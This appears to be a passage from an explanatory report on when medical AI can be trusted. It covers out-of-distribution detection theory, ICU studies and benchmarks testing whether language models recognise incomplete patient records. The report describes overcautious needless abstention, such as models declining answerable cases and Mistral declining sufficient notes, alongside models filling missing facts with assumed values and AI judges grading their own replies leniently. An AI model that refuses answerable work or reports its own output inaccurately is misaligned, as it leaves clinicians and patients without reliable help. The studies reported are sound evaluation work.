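A defender of the claim could reply that the models recombined known mathematics, and some results fit that description. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) discusses a proof about the Riemann zeta function whose stated contribution is to make two existing methods compatible, although it also proves a new sieve, a tool for counting primes. The code that Moshkovitz describes is harder to explain as recombination. If the training range includes everything reachable by combining known ideas, it also includes most human mathematics, and the claim would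 no longer distinguish models from people.

### Why the proofs do not settle the question for medicine

Reasoning beyond past examples works unusually well in mathematics, because the rules stay the same from one problem to the next. In medicine, what held for earlier diseases may not hold for a new one. Doctors can deduce some things about a new disease from physiology, but in January 2020 they could not have worked out the death rate from COVID-19 at each age without observing patients.

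The successful models are also very different from most of those in hospitals. *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* reports that for each result, OpenAI's model used, on average, the equivalent of about three hours of computing by the company's most powerful chatbot service. It could try an approach, find a mistake and start again. A sepsis model that applies a fixed formula to blood pressure and temperature cannot do that, so a proof by a general model is no reason to trust the sepsis model with an unfamiliar patient.

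Mathematics also has a way to catch wrong answers before anyone relies on them. OpenAI translated many of the proofs into Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was checked this way, so mathematicians could be confident in the result before they could follow the argument. Moshkovitz found the paper nearly impossible to read without AI help, and Aaronson wrote the next day that people had apparently understood almost none of the new proofs.

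Leech and colleagues report that the 372 problems were about 9% of the roughly 4,000 that OpenAI had given the model. By October 10, 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof. OpenAI had withdrawn three proofs and repaired 14, so some errors had reached publication, but they had not harmed anyone.

No checker like Lean can confirm a diagnosis before a doctor acts on it. A laboratory can try to grow bacteria from a patient's blood, but this usually takes a day or more, and treatment for suspected sepsis cannot wait that long. Other checks, such as biopsies, carry risks. Even MAI-DxO's high scores came from published cases whose diagnoses were already known. A checker like Lean would still require judgement because it confirms only the statement someone has written down, and Epic's use of billing codes shows how much it matters to choose the right statement.

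In mathematics, a model can fail on nine problems in ten and still be very valuable, because the failures waste little more than computing time. A hospital could not use even a far more accurate model without a way to catch wrong answers before they reached a patient.

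## Can a model detect a case unlike its training data?

Flagging cases that are unlike the training data can catch wrong answers before they reach a patient. These cases, called out-of-distribution, come from a different source than the training data or are of a different kind. A detector gives each case a score for how unfamiliar it looks and flags those above a threshold. Researchers usually test detectors on a mixture of familiar and out-of-distribution cases. The AUROC is then the chance that a random out-of-distribution case gets a higher score than a random familiar one.

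An age limit would flag the 95-year-old patient at the hypothetical hospital. But a scan has thousands of pixels and a patient record has dozens of entries, so developers need a score that accounts for all of them.

### How detectors score a case

The simplest detector uses the model's own confidence. If p(c | x) is the probability that the model gives to class c for input x, then

unfamiliarity = 1 − (highest p(c | x) over all classes c).

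Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) note in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this score is still competitive with much more complex ones. At the invented hospital, however, it is 0.23 for the well-covered 60-year-old and only 0.17 for the 95-year-old.

Another detector measures distance inside the model. The second-to-last layer of a neural network turns each input into a list of numbers, its internal features, and the last layer computes the class probabilities from them. The developer works out the average features μ_c of each class and a covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the features vary and which ones vary together. For a new case with features z, the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class is

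unfamiliarity = lowest value over all classes c of (z − μ_c) Σ⁻¹ (z − μ_c)ᵀ.

The covariance matrix raises the score for unusual combinations of values. Suppose there is a single class and the features are age and blood pressure, each measured in standard deviations from the average, with a correlation of 0.8. A patient who is 1.5 above average in both gets a score of 2.5. A patient who is 1.5 below average in age and 1.5 above in blood pressure gets 22.5, although neither value is rare by itself.

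An ensemble is a set of models trained for the same task, often from different random starting points. They should agree where data is plentiful and may diverge elsewhere. A common measure of their disagreement is

unfamiliarity = H(average prediction) − average of H(each prediction),

where H is entropy, the measure of how evenly a prediction spreads its probability. The subtraction removes uncertainty that all the models share. If every model gives a coin toss a 50% chance of heads, the score is 0.

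The hospital's straight-line model and the alternative that levels off at age 65 both give the 60-year-old a 23% risk, so the score is also 0. They give the 95-year-old risks of 83% and 31%. The average risk, 57%, has an entropy of 0.99 bits, and the two predictions have an average entropy of 0.78 bits, so the score is the difference, 0.21. The score rises only because the models make different assumptions about older patients. An ensemble of only straight-line models would give the 95-year-old similar risks, and the score would be close to 0.

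Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando (2026), in *Position*, identify this shared confident error as a basic weakness of ensembles. They also show that the disagreement among M equally weighted models cannot exceed log M, however unfamiliar the input. Inputs that differ greatly in how unfamiliar they are can therefore get similar scores.

One recommendation is to add a density model, which ignores outcomes and estimates p(x), how common inputs like x are in the training data. A low density means the case is unlike the training data. At the hospital, the density would be close to zero at age 95.

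Li and colleagues object that low density is a different property from coming from another source. By Bayes' rule,

odds that x is out-of-distribution = (density of x among out-of-distribution cases ÷ density of x among familiar cases) × (odds before seeing x).

The training data supply only the denominator of the first fraction. In Li and colleagues' example, familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and out-of-distribution values follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. The true density of familiar values is equally low at −2 and 2, but −2 is almost certainly familiar. Ranking cases by the true density gives an AUROC of about 0.86, while ranking higher values as less familiar gives 0.92. A badly wrong density model centred far to the left would produce the better ranking. Li and colleagues found a similar effect with image features, where detection steadily improved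 as they made a density model fit the familiar images less well.

### Strong and weak distrust

Shahbazi and Asudeh (2022), in *Reliability Evaluation of Individual Predictions*, attach a warning to the data set instead of the model. They imagine a judge who must decide on bail and has a prediction of whether the defendant will reoffend. If the judge wants to set the prediction aside, they could cite a measure of how poorly the data represent this defendant as a reason.

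The warning combines two probabilities. P_o is the probability that the case is an outlier, and P_u is the probability that it lies in an uncertain region, where similar past cases had different outcomes. Treating the two as independent gives

strong distrust = P_o × P_u

weak distrust = P_o + P_u − P_o × P_u.

Strong distrust is high only when the case has both problems, while weak distrust is high when it has either.

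To find P_o, the program measures the distance from the new case to its k-th nearest record. It then computes r, the share of existing records whose own k-th neighbour is no further away than that. The user estimates what share of the data are outliers and how uncertain that estimate is. In Shahbazi and Asudeh's example there are ten records, k is 2, and the user expects 20% outliers with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The new case is 0.286 from its second-nearest record, further than the equivalent distance for nine of the ten records, so r is 0.9. The probability that the cutoff for outliers lies at or below 0.9 is

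P_o = Φ((0.9 − 0.8) / 0.1) = Φ(1) = 0.84,

where Φ(1) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below 1.

One simple choice for P_u is the entropy of the outcomes among the nearest records. With the same settings, the hospital's 95-year-old has an r of 1 and a P_o of 0.98. The nearest records belong to 65-year-olds, 31% of whom had the complication, so P_u is 0.89. Strong distrust is 0.87 and weak distrust is almost 1. A 60-year-old with a typical r of 0.5 has a P_o of about 0.001 and a P_u of 0.78, so strong distrust is close to 0 but weak distrust is 0.78.

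Weak distrust thus gives a serious warning about a patient whose risk the hospital can check against hundreds of records. Strong distrust avoids this, but it would have missed the 95-year-old if all the 65-year-olds had avoided the complication, because P_u would have been 0. Shahbazi and Asudeh illustrate the same danger with two outliers, each of whose neighbours all have the same label. The model is right about one by luck and wrong about the other, and strong distrust is low for both. Showing the judge or doctor P_o and P_u separately is therefore more informative than showing only the combined score.

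In Shahbazi and Asudeh's experiments, models made more errors on cases with higher distrust, across several types of data and models. They recommend not relying on predictions for such cases in critical decisions.

### What the impossibility theorems assume

Every detector so far depends on an assumption about how unfamiliar cases differ from familiar ones. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) prove that every method needs one. They call detection learnable if some training procedure, given only familiar examples, gets ever closer to the best performance its family of functions allows. It must do this at a guaranteed rate for every combination of familiar and unfamiliar cases under consideration.

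Their first impossibility theorem shows that detection is not learnable when the cases are unrestricted, so that familiar and unfamiliar ones may overlap, and the family contains at least two functions that disagree about what to flag. For example, suppose the hospital's own patients are aged 30 to 65 and it begins to receive transfers aged 60 to 90. A 62-year-old could belong to either group. Whether to flag this patient depends on how common transfers are, and the old records don't contain that information.

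The second theorem rules out overlap but makes three assumptions about the family of functions:

- For every possible input, at least one function in the family would flag it.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which means there is a limit to how many cases it can divide into "flag" and "accept" in every possible way.
- There is no limit to how many different inputs a function in the family can accept as familiar.

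Detection is still not learnable under these conditions. This is surprising because a finite VC dimension normally guarantees that a model can learn from examples of both classes. Here the examples come from only one class, and the family is not flexible enough to draw every boundary that might be needed. Fang and colleagues prove similar theorems for detectors judged by AUROC.

Detection becomes possible when some of these assumptions fail. Fang and colleagues show that, for standard fully connected neural networks and with no overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, detection is learnable exactly when the number of possible inputs is finite. In principle, a detector could then collect examples until it had seen nearly every familiar input, and flag everything else. Digital images meet this condition, but even a greyscale image of 28 by 28 pixels has about 10^1888 possible versions,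 so the guarantee is of little practical use.

Fang and colleagues give a more realistic condition for settings where the inputs stay within bounds and the familiar cases come from one of a finite number of known distributions. Detection is then learnable exactly when a single function can be close to the best at classifying the familiar cases and also close to the best at rejecting every kind of unfamiliar case that might accompany them. They call this condition compatibility. They expect detection to work for images that differ clearly from the familiar ones in both subject and style, but advise against expecting any method to work everywhere.

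### When familiar and unfamiliar cases do not overlap

In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) ask whether a weaker guarantee would change the result. Fang and colleagues require a single number of examples, fixed in advance, to be enough for every distribution under consideration. Garov and Chaudhuri also consider procedures that may keep collecting examples until they have enough for the particular distribution.

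Detection can be unreliable even when the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar (out-of-distribution) cases do not overlap. Any finite set of familiar examples is consistent with infinitely many pairs of such distributions, so a detector may be wrong whether it accepts or rejects an input it has never seen. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that if a share α of cases is out-of-distribution, no method can guarantee an error rate below α(1 − α). When one case in ten is out-of-distribution, that limit is 9%, only slightly below the 10% error rate of accepting every case.

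This result allows any function as a detector, so a more flexible model would not solve the problem. It also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that a finite VC dimension would be enough whenever a perfect detector exists. The counterexample uses detectors that accept every value from 0 to 1 except one. A learner cannot identify the exception from familiar values, however many it is given.

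Garov and Chaudhuri then add further assumptions to see which of them make detection possible.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable with enough examples? | Is there a number of examples that is always enough? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| A gap of known minimum width separates the two groups | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
| The density of one group changes gradually, within a known limit | Yes | Yes, if the familiar region has a known maximum size |
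| The familiar region is convex | Not with two or more features | Not with two or more features |
| The familiar region is convex and its cases have a density | Yes | Not with two or more features |

If the hospital knows that unfamiliar patients are always more than five years older or younger than every familiar one, it can accept anyone within five years of a patient on record. It would accept patients aged 25 to 70, flag the 95-year-old and never accept an unfamiliar patient. But the hospital cannot learn from its records that the gap is five years wide, so someone has to know that from another source.

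A convex region has no dents or holes, so the detector can accept everything inside the convex hull of the records. This method fails if nearly all familiar cases lie on the region's edge, such as the rim of a circle, because the hull of any finite sample leaves out most of the rim. Requiring the distribution of cases to have a density rules out such a concentration.

Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors do better in practice than in the worst case because real data and test datasets often have helpful properties such as gaps. A good test result is therefore evidence about the kinds of unfamiliar case in the test, but new kinds may lack those properties.

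### Why a cat-dog classifier accepts an aeroplane

Li and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from experiments with image classifiers. A network that learns to separate cats from dogs needs only the features that differ between them. Training does not reward it for recording whether an image shows an animal at all, so if an aeroplane happens to match the features the network uses to identify dogs, the network can label it a dog with high confidence.

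In one experiment, a network trained on photographs of aeroplanes, cats and trucks was 95% accurate on those three classes. When the Mahalanobis distance was used to flag photographs of dogs as unlike the training data, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than chance, because the dogs' internal features almost completely overlapped with the cats'. The network could tell cats from aeroplanes and trucks without learning any feature that distinguishes a cat from a dog.

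Li and colleagues then estimated how much better a detector could do with the same features. Using the features of four networks trained on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories, they trained a second classifier, the oracle, to separate familiar from out-of-distribution images. The oracle learned from labelled examples of both, which a real detector would not have. On the hardest collection, it still could not clearly separate new images of the two kinds. Li and colleagues conclude that the networks had discarded some of the necessary information, and that no score computed from these features could recover it. However, the oracle could only draw a flat boundary through the features, so a more flexible classifier might have found differences it missed.

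The Mahalanobis distance also performed worse than the oracle because most features were irrelevant to any particular kind of unfamiliar image and only added noise. Keeping only the most useful features raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. But the team needed the out-of-distribution images to identify them, and a selection that helped with one collection made detection worse on others.

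Confidence scores failed for a different reason. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, so a network may reasonably assign low confidence to any one label for a familiar image. Li and colleagues found that confidence scores separated these photographs from out-of-distribution ones with an AUROC of only about 0.6. The network also gave images of striped textures, which belonged to none of its categories, confidence scores as high as those for familiar images.

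The team set thresholds on 14 networks to accept 95% of familiar images. On average, detectors based on confidence and similar scores also accepted more than 60% of out-of-distribution images. If one in every 100 cases at a hospital were out-of-distribution, a detector with these rates would flag about 54 of every 1,000 cases. About four of those flagged would be out-of-distribution, and the detector would miss about six others.

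### Larger models and other remedies

A larger network trained on more varied images keeps more features, so it should recognise more kinds of unfamiliar image. Li and colleagues found that detection does improve this way, but slowly. With the largest network they tested, trained on images from across the internet, the oracle still fell more than 5% short of a perfect AUROC on the hard collection. Every practical detector did worse than the oracle.

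One objection to using an ensemble's disagreement to detect unfamiliar cases is that the disagreement shrinks as familiar data accumulate, because fewer models remain plausible. With unlimited familiar data, an ensemble of cat-dog classifiers would stop disagreeing even about an aeroplane, which it has no label for. In an experiment that varied only a network's last layer, adding familiar training data did make detection worse. This is weaker evidence against ensembles of whole networks, because large networks with different random starting points can settle on different solutions even when they have plenty of data.

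Developers can also show the model some unfamiliar examples in training. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". The network put bottles and cans in "other" but often failed to put hamsters and mice there, which look more like porcupines than like cups. Another method trains the network to be uncertain about a broad collection of outside images. This improved detection in most tests, but the network's accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by more than 10%.

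A hospital with a new scanner usually wants a model that can read the new images. If the model flagged all of them, the staff would have to work without its help. Li and colleagues therefore separate changes that leave the correct label the same, such as a new scanner, from cases for which the model has no correct label, such as a new disease. They want a model to handle the first kind and flag the second.

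### What ensembles add in recent benchmarks

Ensembles do help in tests on standard image collections. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, trained an ensemble on small photographs in ten categories and tested it on three other collections. The entropy-based measure of disagreement had AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.87. A measure that ignored the models' confidence whenever they agreed on the most likely label scored 0.76 to 0.78. Hofman and colleagues caution that the ranking of methods may depend on the kind of unfamiliar image, and cite Li and colleagues' criticism.

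*probly* (Hofman, Damke and colleagues, 2026) presents a software package for measuring uncertainty and uses it in a later, larger comparison of 23 methods. "Near" images show objects similar to those in the training categories, while "far" images are more clearly different. For ImageNet, the far images include textures and photographs of plant and animal species.

The table gives AUROCs for four of the methods. The credal wrapper turns an ensemble's predictions into a range of possible probabilities instead of an average. SNGP (spectral-normalised neural Gaussian process) is a single network designed to preserve distances between inputs, so that its uncertainty grows with a case's distance from the training examples.

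| Method | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far | Ten categories, near | Ten categories, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 0.777 | 0.779 | 0.872 | 0.912 |
| Ensemble | 0.783 | 0.820 | 0.901 | 0.928 |
| Credal wrapper | 0.800 | 0.828 | 0.918 | 0.952 |
| SNGP | 0.752 | 0.767 | 0.847 | 0.884 |

The ensemble beat the single network in all four tests, but on near images from ImageNet the difference was only 0.006. Even a detector that scores 0.82 ranks the familiar image as the stranger one in about 18 of every 100 pairs. If Li and colleagues are right, some unfamiliar images will remain undetected even when ensembles help, because the networks lack the features to recognise them. These scores are low enough to allow for many such images.

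Averages can also hide why an ensemble is uncertain. Aldomà and colleagues gave a five-network ensemble a mixture of familiar photographs and images of house numbers. House numbers were more common among the images with the most uncertain predictions, but that group also included many ambiguous familiar photographs, so rejecting it would have removed both. The researchers also found that disagreement among the networks tended to rise with ordinary ambiguity, so it did not isolate what the networks had never seen.

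### Unfamiliar patients in intensive care

The best method for images may not be the best for patient records. In *Towards Trustworthy AI in Healthcare*, Lindenmeyer, Blattmann and colleagues (2025) used the first 48 hours of data from 21,139 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to predict death in hospital. An ensemble and an SNGP model had similar accuracy, with AUROCs of about 0.85, but SNGP gave better estimates of the uncertainty caused by gaps in its training data. In the image benchmark, SNGP did worse than even an ordinary single network.

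Lindenmeyer and colleagues had to create their unfamiliar patients by replacing entries in records with random numbers or swapping entries between patients. Real patients of an unfamiliar kind have records that make medical sense, so they may be harder to detect. The team also explains that distance between patients is difficult to define because records mix categories with measurements, cover different lengths of time and include different tests. One odd heart-rate reading may matter far less than one unexpected drug, but a distance formula has to put both on the same scale.

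*ICU readmission and mortality risk prediction* (Dam, de Bruin and colleagues, 2025) examined whether models do worse on real patients who look unlike those in their training data. The Dutch study used data from 44,837 intensive-care patients at an academic hospital in Amsterdam and two large teaching hospitals. The models predicted whether a patient would return to intensive care or die within seven days of leaving it, which happened to about 7% of patients. The team trained one model for each hospital and another on the combined data from the two teaching hospitals.

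To measure unfamiliarity, the team used an autoencoder, a network that compresses a patient's data into fewer numbers and then tries to reconstruct the original. It learns to do this well for patients like those in its training data. A typical score is

unfamiliarity = sum over all entries of (recorded value − reconstructed value)².

A high score therefore means that the patient's values do not fit the patterns the autoencoder learned.

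On its own patients, the academic hospital's model had an AUROC of 0.765, compared with 0.711 for the pooled model. But the academic hospital's model got worse as unfamiliarity scores rose, while the other models stayed fairly stable at a lower level. Above the 99th percentile of unfamiliarity, all the models declined by similar amounts. The top 1% of the whole study population is fewer than 450 people, of whom about 30 would have been readmitted or died at the average rate. With so few cases, the size of the decline is uncertain, but it is evidence that extreme scores are a useful warning.

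The steady decline of the academic hospital's model is harder to interpret. The scores came from an autoencoder trained on patients at the two teaching hospitals, so they measured how much a patient differed from that group. The academic hospital's model had learned from different patients, and its training data could still have included people similar to those with high scores. The mix of patients probably explains much of the pattern, because the models performed about equally well once the team excluded heart surgery patients.

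Heart surgery patients also show why a low score would not make a prediction safe. At the academic hospital, 2.2% of them were readmitted or died within the week, but the model from OLVG, one of the teaching hospitals, predicted an average of 8.5%, almost four times the actual rate. Poor coverage is an unlikely explanation, since about 60% of OLVG's own patients had had heart surgery. The model also ranked the academic hospital's heart surgery patients by risk nearly as well as the local model did, with an AUROC of 0.756 against 0.773.

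A very high unfamiliarity score is a reason for a clinician to check the record for mistakes and to ask whether the patient belongs to a group missing from the training data. If the hospital has tracked the model's accuracy at different scores, as Dam and colleagues did, the clinician can also judge how much weight to give the prediction. The score does not show whether the predicted risk is too high or too low, and the prediction may still be correct. An ordinary score shows only that the patient's recorded values resemble those in the training data. A doctor at the academic hospital could not have learned from it that OLVG's model overstated the risk after heart surgery, because the team found that error only by comparing the predictions with patients' outcomes.

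## Can a model tell when a patient's record holds too little to decide?

A patient's record can lack the fact needed for a decision even when the patient resembles thousands of others in the training data. The 60-year-old at the hypothetical hospital, for example, has no lung test on record. A system that detects unfamiliar patients would not flag this gap. Recent research on such gaps mostly tests language models, because they accept incomplete records and can respond that more information is needed.

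### When a missing fact matters

A gap in the record does not always prevent a decision. Doctors use the CHADS2 score to judge the risk of stroke in people with atrial fibrillation, a common irregular heartbeat. The score gives one point each for heart failure, high blood pressure, diabetes and being 75 or older, and two points for an earlier stroke or mini-stroke. A total of two or more means high risk.

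If a record mentions only an earlier stroke, the total is between 2 and 6, so the patient is at high risk whatever the other facts are. If the record mentions only high blood pressure, the total could be anything from 1 to 6, so the doctor has to find out more. Missing facts can also be harmless when the score is low. A 65-year-old without diabetes, heart failure or an earlier stroke scores at most 1, even if nobody has measured their blood pressure.

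Watanabe, Kobashi and colleagues (2026), in *ClinDet-Bench*, express this as a rule. Let S_min and S_max be the lowest and highest totals that the known facts allow, and let T be the threshold. The answer is determinable if

S_min ≥ T or S_max < T

and undeterminable if

S_min < T ≤ S_max.

An ordinary program can apply this rule perfectly to a fixed score by filling every gap first with the lowest possible value and then with the highest. Most clinical questions have no list of items and points, so no such program exists for them. Scores like CHADS2 are useful for testing language models because the right response to every incomplete record is known.

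### ClinDet-Bench

The benchmark covers 16 scores for conditions such as pneumonia, appendicitis and sepsis. A physician wrote 94 short cases: 32 with complete information, 30 with gaps that did not affect the answer, and 32 with gaps that did. Eight language models had to reply "met", "not met" or "unable to determine". Each model was tested only on the scores whose rules it had already explained correctly.

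Watanabe and colleagues used three prompts. The first asked only for the answer, and the second told the model to think step by step. The third added a warning that mistakes would have extreme consequences and told the model to choose "unable to determine" if it was unsure. On complete cases, every model was right at least 93% of the time with every prompt. The table gives the share of correct replies to incomplete cases for four of the models.

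| Model | Determinable: plain | Determinable: step by step | Determinable: with warning | Undeterminable: plain | Undeterminable: step by step | Undeterminable: with warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.11 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.43 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.93 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.57 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.73 | 0.86 |

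With the plain prompt, GPT-5.2 recognised only 3 of the 28 cases in which the patient's record held too little to decide. With step-by-step reasoning, it recognised 16 but still gave the other 12 patients a verdict that their records could not support.

With the warning, Gemini 3 Pro's score on undeterminable cases rose from 0.43 to 0.67, and it still answered every determinable case correctly. This result does not fit Watanabe and colleagues' conclusion that reducing premature answers inevitably increases needless abstention. Llama 4 Maverick's results do fit it, since the warning improved its replies to undeterminable cases but also made it decline more of the determinable ones. Each figure is based on about 20 to 30 cases, so one case changes it by three to five percentage points.

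The step-by-step replies show that in 82% of the errors, the model filled in missing facts with plausible values and then scored the patient as though the record were complete. One case described a 46-year-old man with acute pancreatitis. The relevant score has eight items, and three abnormal ones mean severe disease. The record showed four normal items and omitted the other four, all blood tests. Gemini 3 Pro listed the missing tests and noted that at least three would have to be abnormal for the disease to count as severe. It then answered "not met" because the known results were normal.

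The model's reply treats an unlikely outcome as an impossible one. If each missing test independently had a 20% chance of being abnormal, the chance of three or more abnormal results would be about 3%, and if each had a 50% chance, it would be 31%. One illness can also disturb several of these tests at once, which would make three abnormal results more likely than these figures suggest. A doctor might reasonably accept a 3% risk, depending on the costs that Chow's rule compares. But the model had no estimate of the risk, and a blood sample would have settled the question.

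Another 14% of the errors came from assuming that any missing information made the question unanswerable. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to say whether a newborn's Apgar score, a quick check of condition after birth, was normal (at least 7). The record did not mention muscle tone, but the other items already added up to 7 and muscle tone can only add points, so the score was normal. The model replied that it could not determine the answer because one item was missing.

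Asking the models to check their own replies did not help. With the plain prompt, OpenAI's o3-pro approved all 32 of its replies to undeterminable cases, though only 11 of those replies were right.

No doctors took the test, though Watanabe and colleagues reasoned that people could in theory score 100% because the rule always gives a definite answer. The results therefore show that the models do worse than the rule, but not whether they do worse than a busy doctor, who might also assume that an unmeasured blood value is normal.

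### Offering the model a way to decline

Newer models did better in a July 2026 test that gave them stronger hints. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) altered 100 questions from an American medical licensing exam in two ways. One version removed the correct answer and added the option "None of the other answers is correct." The other removed the description of the patient and added an option saying there was not enough information. In both versions, the prompt told the models that such an option might appear and that they should choose it if it was the most appropriate.

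| Model | Original questions answered correctly | Chose "none correct" when the answer was missing | Chose "not enough information" when the patient description was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 92 | 82 | 80 |
| GPT-5.5 | 94 | 88 | 83 |
| Grok 4.3 | 96 | 89 | 90 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96 | 94 | 85 |

These figures are higher than most of the scores on undeterminable cases in ClinDet-Bench, but that does not show that models have improved. A question with no patient in it is more obviously incomplete than a ClinDet-Bench case, which reads like a normal record. Declining was also the right response to every altered question, so the test could not detect needless abstention, and a model that always declined would have scored 100.

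Removing text does not always remove the facts a question depends on. When Afrasyab repeated the test with shorter questions from another exam collection, the four models gave an ordinary answer to 86% to 92% of the questions without a patient description. Most of these questions could be answered from the remaining text, so Afrasyab attributes the result to a fault in the test.

In *Knowing When to Abstain*, Machcha, Yerra and colleagues (2026) used a language model to find and delete the details needed to answer each question. Their benchmark, MedAbstain, compares the original and altered questions, each with and without an option to abstain. The team measured uncertainty by the size of conformal prediction sets, which contain all the answers a model has not ruled out. Adding the option to abstain enlarged these sets far more than deleting the crucial details did. Part of that effect may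 arise simply because the extra option gives each set one more possible member. Still, a model whose certainty depended on the evidence should have become much less certain when those details were deleted.

Human reviewers checked a sample of the altered questions and judged that the model should abstain on 78% of them. When the model abstained, the reviewers agreed 71% of the time, but it abstained on only 13% of the questions where they thought it should. These percentages are consistent with a sample of 49 questions and seven abstentions, so they are rough estimates.

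*How Reliable Are System-One Decisions in Medicine?* (Du, Zhao and colleagues, October 2026) compared two versions of Jev, a model built for quick decisions, with 21 other models that had to answer immediately. Jev, from the company TypeSafe AI, scores a list of options directly and writes out no reasoning. When the researchers replaced the correct answer with "none of the above", accuracy fell for 21 of the 23 models. The newer version of Jev fell from 77.7% to 66.3%. Even on questions it had originally answered correctly, it chose "none of the above" only 71% of the time. In this test the patient's record was complete and only the list of answers was incomplete, as it is when a network must label a fox either "cat" or "dog".

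Du and colleagues also kept the correct answer and added an option to abstain. The newer Jev abstained on 4.4% of questions and got 77.3% of the rest right, compared with 76.8% of all the questions before the option was added. Its original answers to those same remaining questions had been 77.4% accurate. Accuracy therefore rose by half a percentage point because Jev skipped some harder questions, and its answers to the rest did not improve.

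### Open-ended conversations

Patients and doctors rarely give a model a list of options. To test free conversation, Afrasyab took 50 health conversations and deleted the second half of the user's last message. A reply counted as appropriate if it acknowledged the missing information, expressed suitable uncertainty or asked a question. It failed if it gave a confident answer as though nothing were missing.

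Grading such replies takes judgement, and the results depended on which models did the grading. When GPT-5.5 was the only judge, its own replies failed in 14% of the conversations, the second-lowest failure rate of the four models. When the other three models judged the same replies, its failure rate was 30%. Claude Opus 4.8 had the lowest failure rate in both cases, at 6% and 8%.

Two independent clinicians then graded a sample of 50 replies without knowing which model had written them. One found 52% appropriate and the other 70%, while the four AI judges approved between 66% and 84%. All four judges were clearly more lenient than the stricter clinician, but only GPT-5.5 was clearly more lenient than the second clinician. Agreement among the AI judges was not a safe substitute for a clinician either, since the stricter clinician rejected about a quarter of the 31 replies that all four approved.

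The clinicians disagreed with each other on 13 of the 50 replies. Afrasyab suggests they may have applied different but defensible policies. One doctor may want a model to ask before giving any advice, while another may accept conditional advice that mentions the uncertainty. For example, a user's question about cocaine broke off mid-word. Gemini 3.5 Flash pointed out that the question seemed incomplete, guessed the rest and answered with a firm "no" and safety advice. The AI judge marked this as a failure, though some clinicians might prefer it to a request for clarification.

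The deletions were also crude. The 50 graded replies came from 33 shortened messages, of which Afrasyab judged that 14 were still answerable and that seven asked for administrative or rewriting help, where medical caution was irrelevant. The gap between AI judges and humans was wider for the 28 replies to clinical messages that did lack necessary information. Afrasyab made these classifications alone and also served as a third rater of the replies, but the finding that the AI judges were more lenient than the stricter clinician does not depend on Afrasyab's grades.

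### Diagnosing before the evidence is in

Real records usually grow over time, so a model also has to decide whether to wait for more information. Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Before You Diagnose*, built a test called Safe-Psych using 1,048 notes from a Romanian psychiatric hospital. Each note has up to five sections, including the symptoms at admission, the psychiatrist's examination and psychological tests. Two psychiatrists decided whether each note supported a diagnosis and, if so, which section first made one possible. In 90% of cases they agreed on whether there was enough information, and a third psychiatrist settled the rest.

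The nine models first read whole notes and were allowed to abstain. Most of them diagnosed more than 60% of the patients whose notes the psychiatrists had found insufficient, and Gemma-3-27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral-3.1-24B was more cautious, but it also declined to diagnose nearly 60% of the patients whose notes were sufficient. Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so the figures for those notes are based on roughly a hundred patients.

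When the models received one section at a time and the prompt did not mention asking for more, most of their diagnoses came too early. At the first section, GPT-5.4 asked for more information in only about a quarter of the cases that called for it. Early diagnoses were less accurate than those made once the psychiatrists thought the evidence sufficient. Telling the models that they could ask or abstain reduced premature diagnoses but left many patients with no diagnosis. As in ClinDet-Bench, prompting affected how often the models declined much more than whether they declined the right cases.

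### Training a model to judge its evidence

*Each Insufficient in Its Own Way* (Li, Shung and Stadie, October 2026) presents a method that trains for that second ability directly, called SuffiCE (sufficiency confidence estimation). Before a language model answers, SuffiCE produces a number that should equal the model's chance of answering correctly from the evidence it has.

1. The team takes a case with a known diagnosis and divides its record into parts, such as history, examination, imaging and other tests. Different selections of these parts form different evidence states of the same case.
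2. The model answers ten times from each evidence state. If four answers are correct, the success rate is 0.4.
3. A copy of the model then reads the evidence state and a prompt asking whether the information is sufficient. It can reply A, for "answer now", or S, for "seek more information". The team reads off the scores a and s that the model gives the two letters and computes its confidence as e^a / (e^a + e^s).
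4. Training adjusts the copy so that this confidence c approaches the success rate p, by reducing the loss −p log c − (1 − p) log(1 − c). The loss is lowest when c equals p.

Comparing a model's confidence across different evidence states matters because it can be calibrated on average without responding to the evidence. Suppose a model diagnoses a patient correctly 20% of the time from the history alone and 100% of the time with a biopsy result. A confidence of 60% in both states would be right on average but would give no reason to order the biopsy. Li and colleagues prove that the squared error in confidence splits into the error in each case's average and the error in how confidence changes between states of the same case. In this example, all of the error is in the second part.

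A case of Hirschsprung disease, in which part of the bowel lacks nerve cells, illustrates the method. The patient is a two-day-old boy with a swollen abdomen who has vomited bile.

| Evidence | Success rate | Confidence before training | Confidence after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| History | 0.20 | 0.96 | 0.50 |
| History and X-ray | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.51 |
| History, X-ray and biopsy | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

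The X-ray reveals a blockage but not its cause, and the biopsy confirms the disease. Before training, the model was almost certain from the start. After training, its confidence stayed near 50% until it received the biopsy result. That was still too high when it had only the patient's history, but with a threshold of 80%, the model would now have sought more information.

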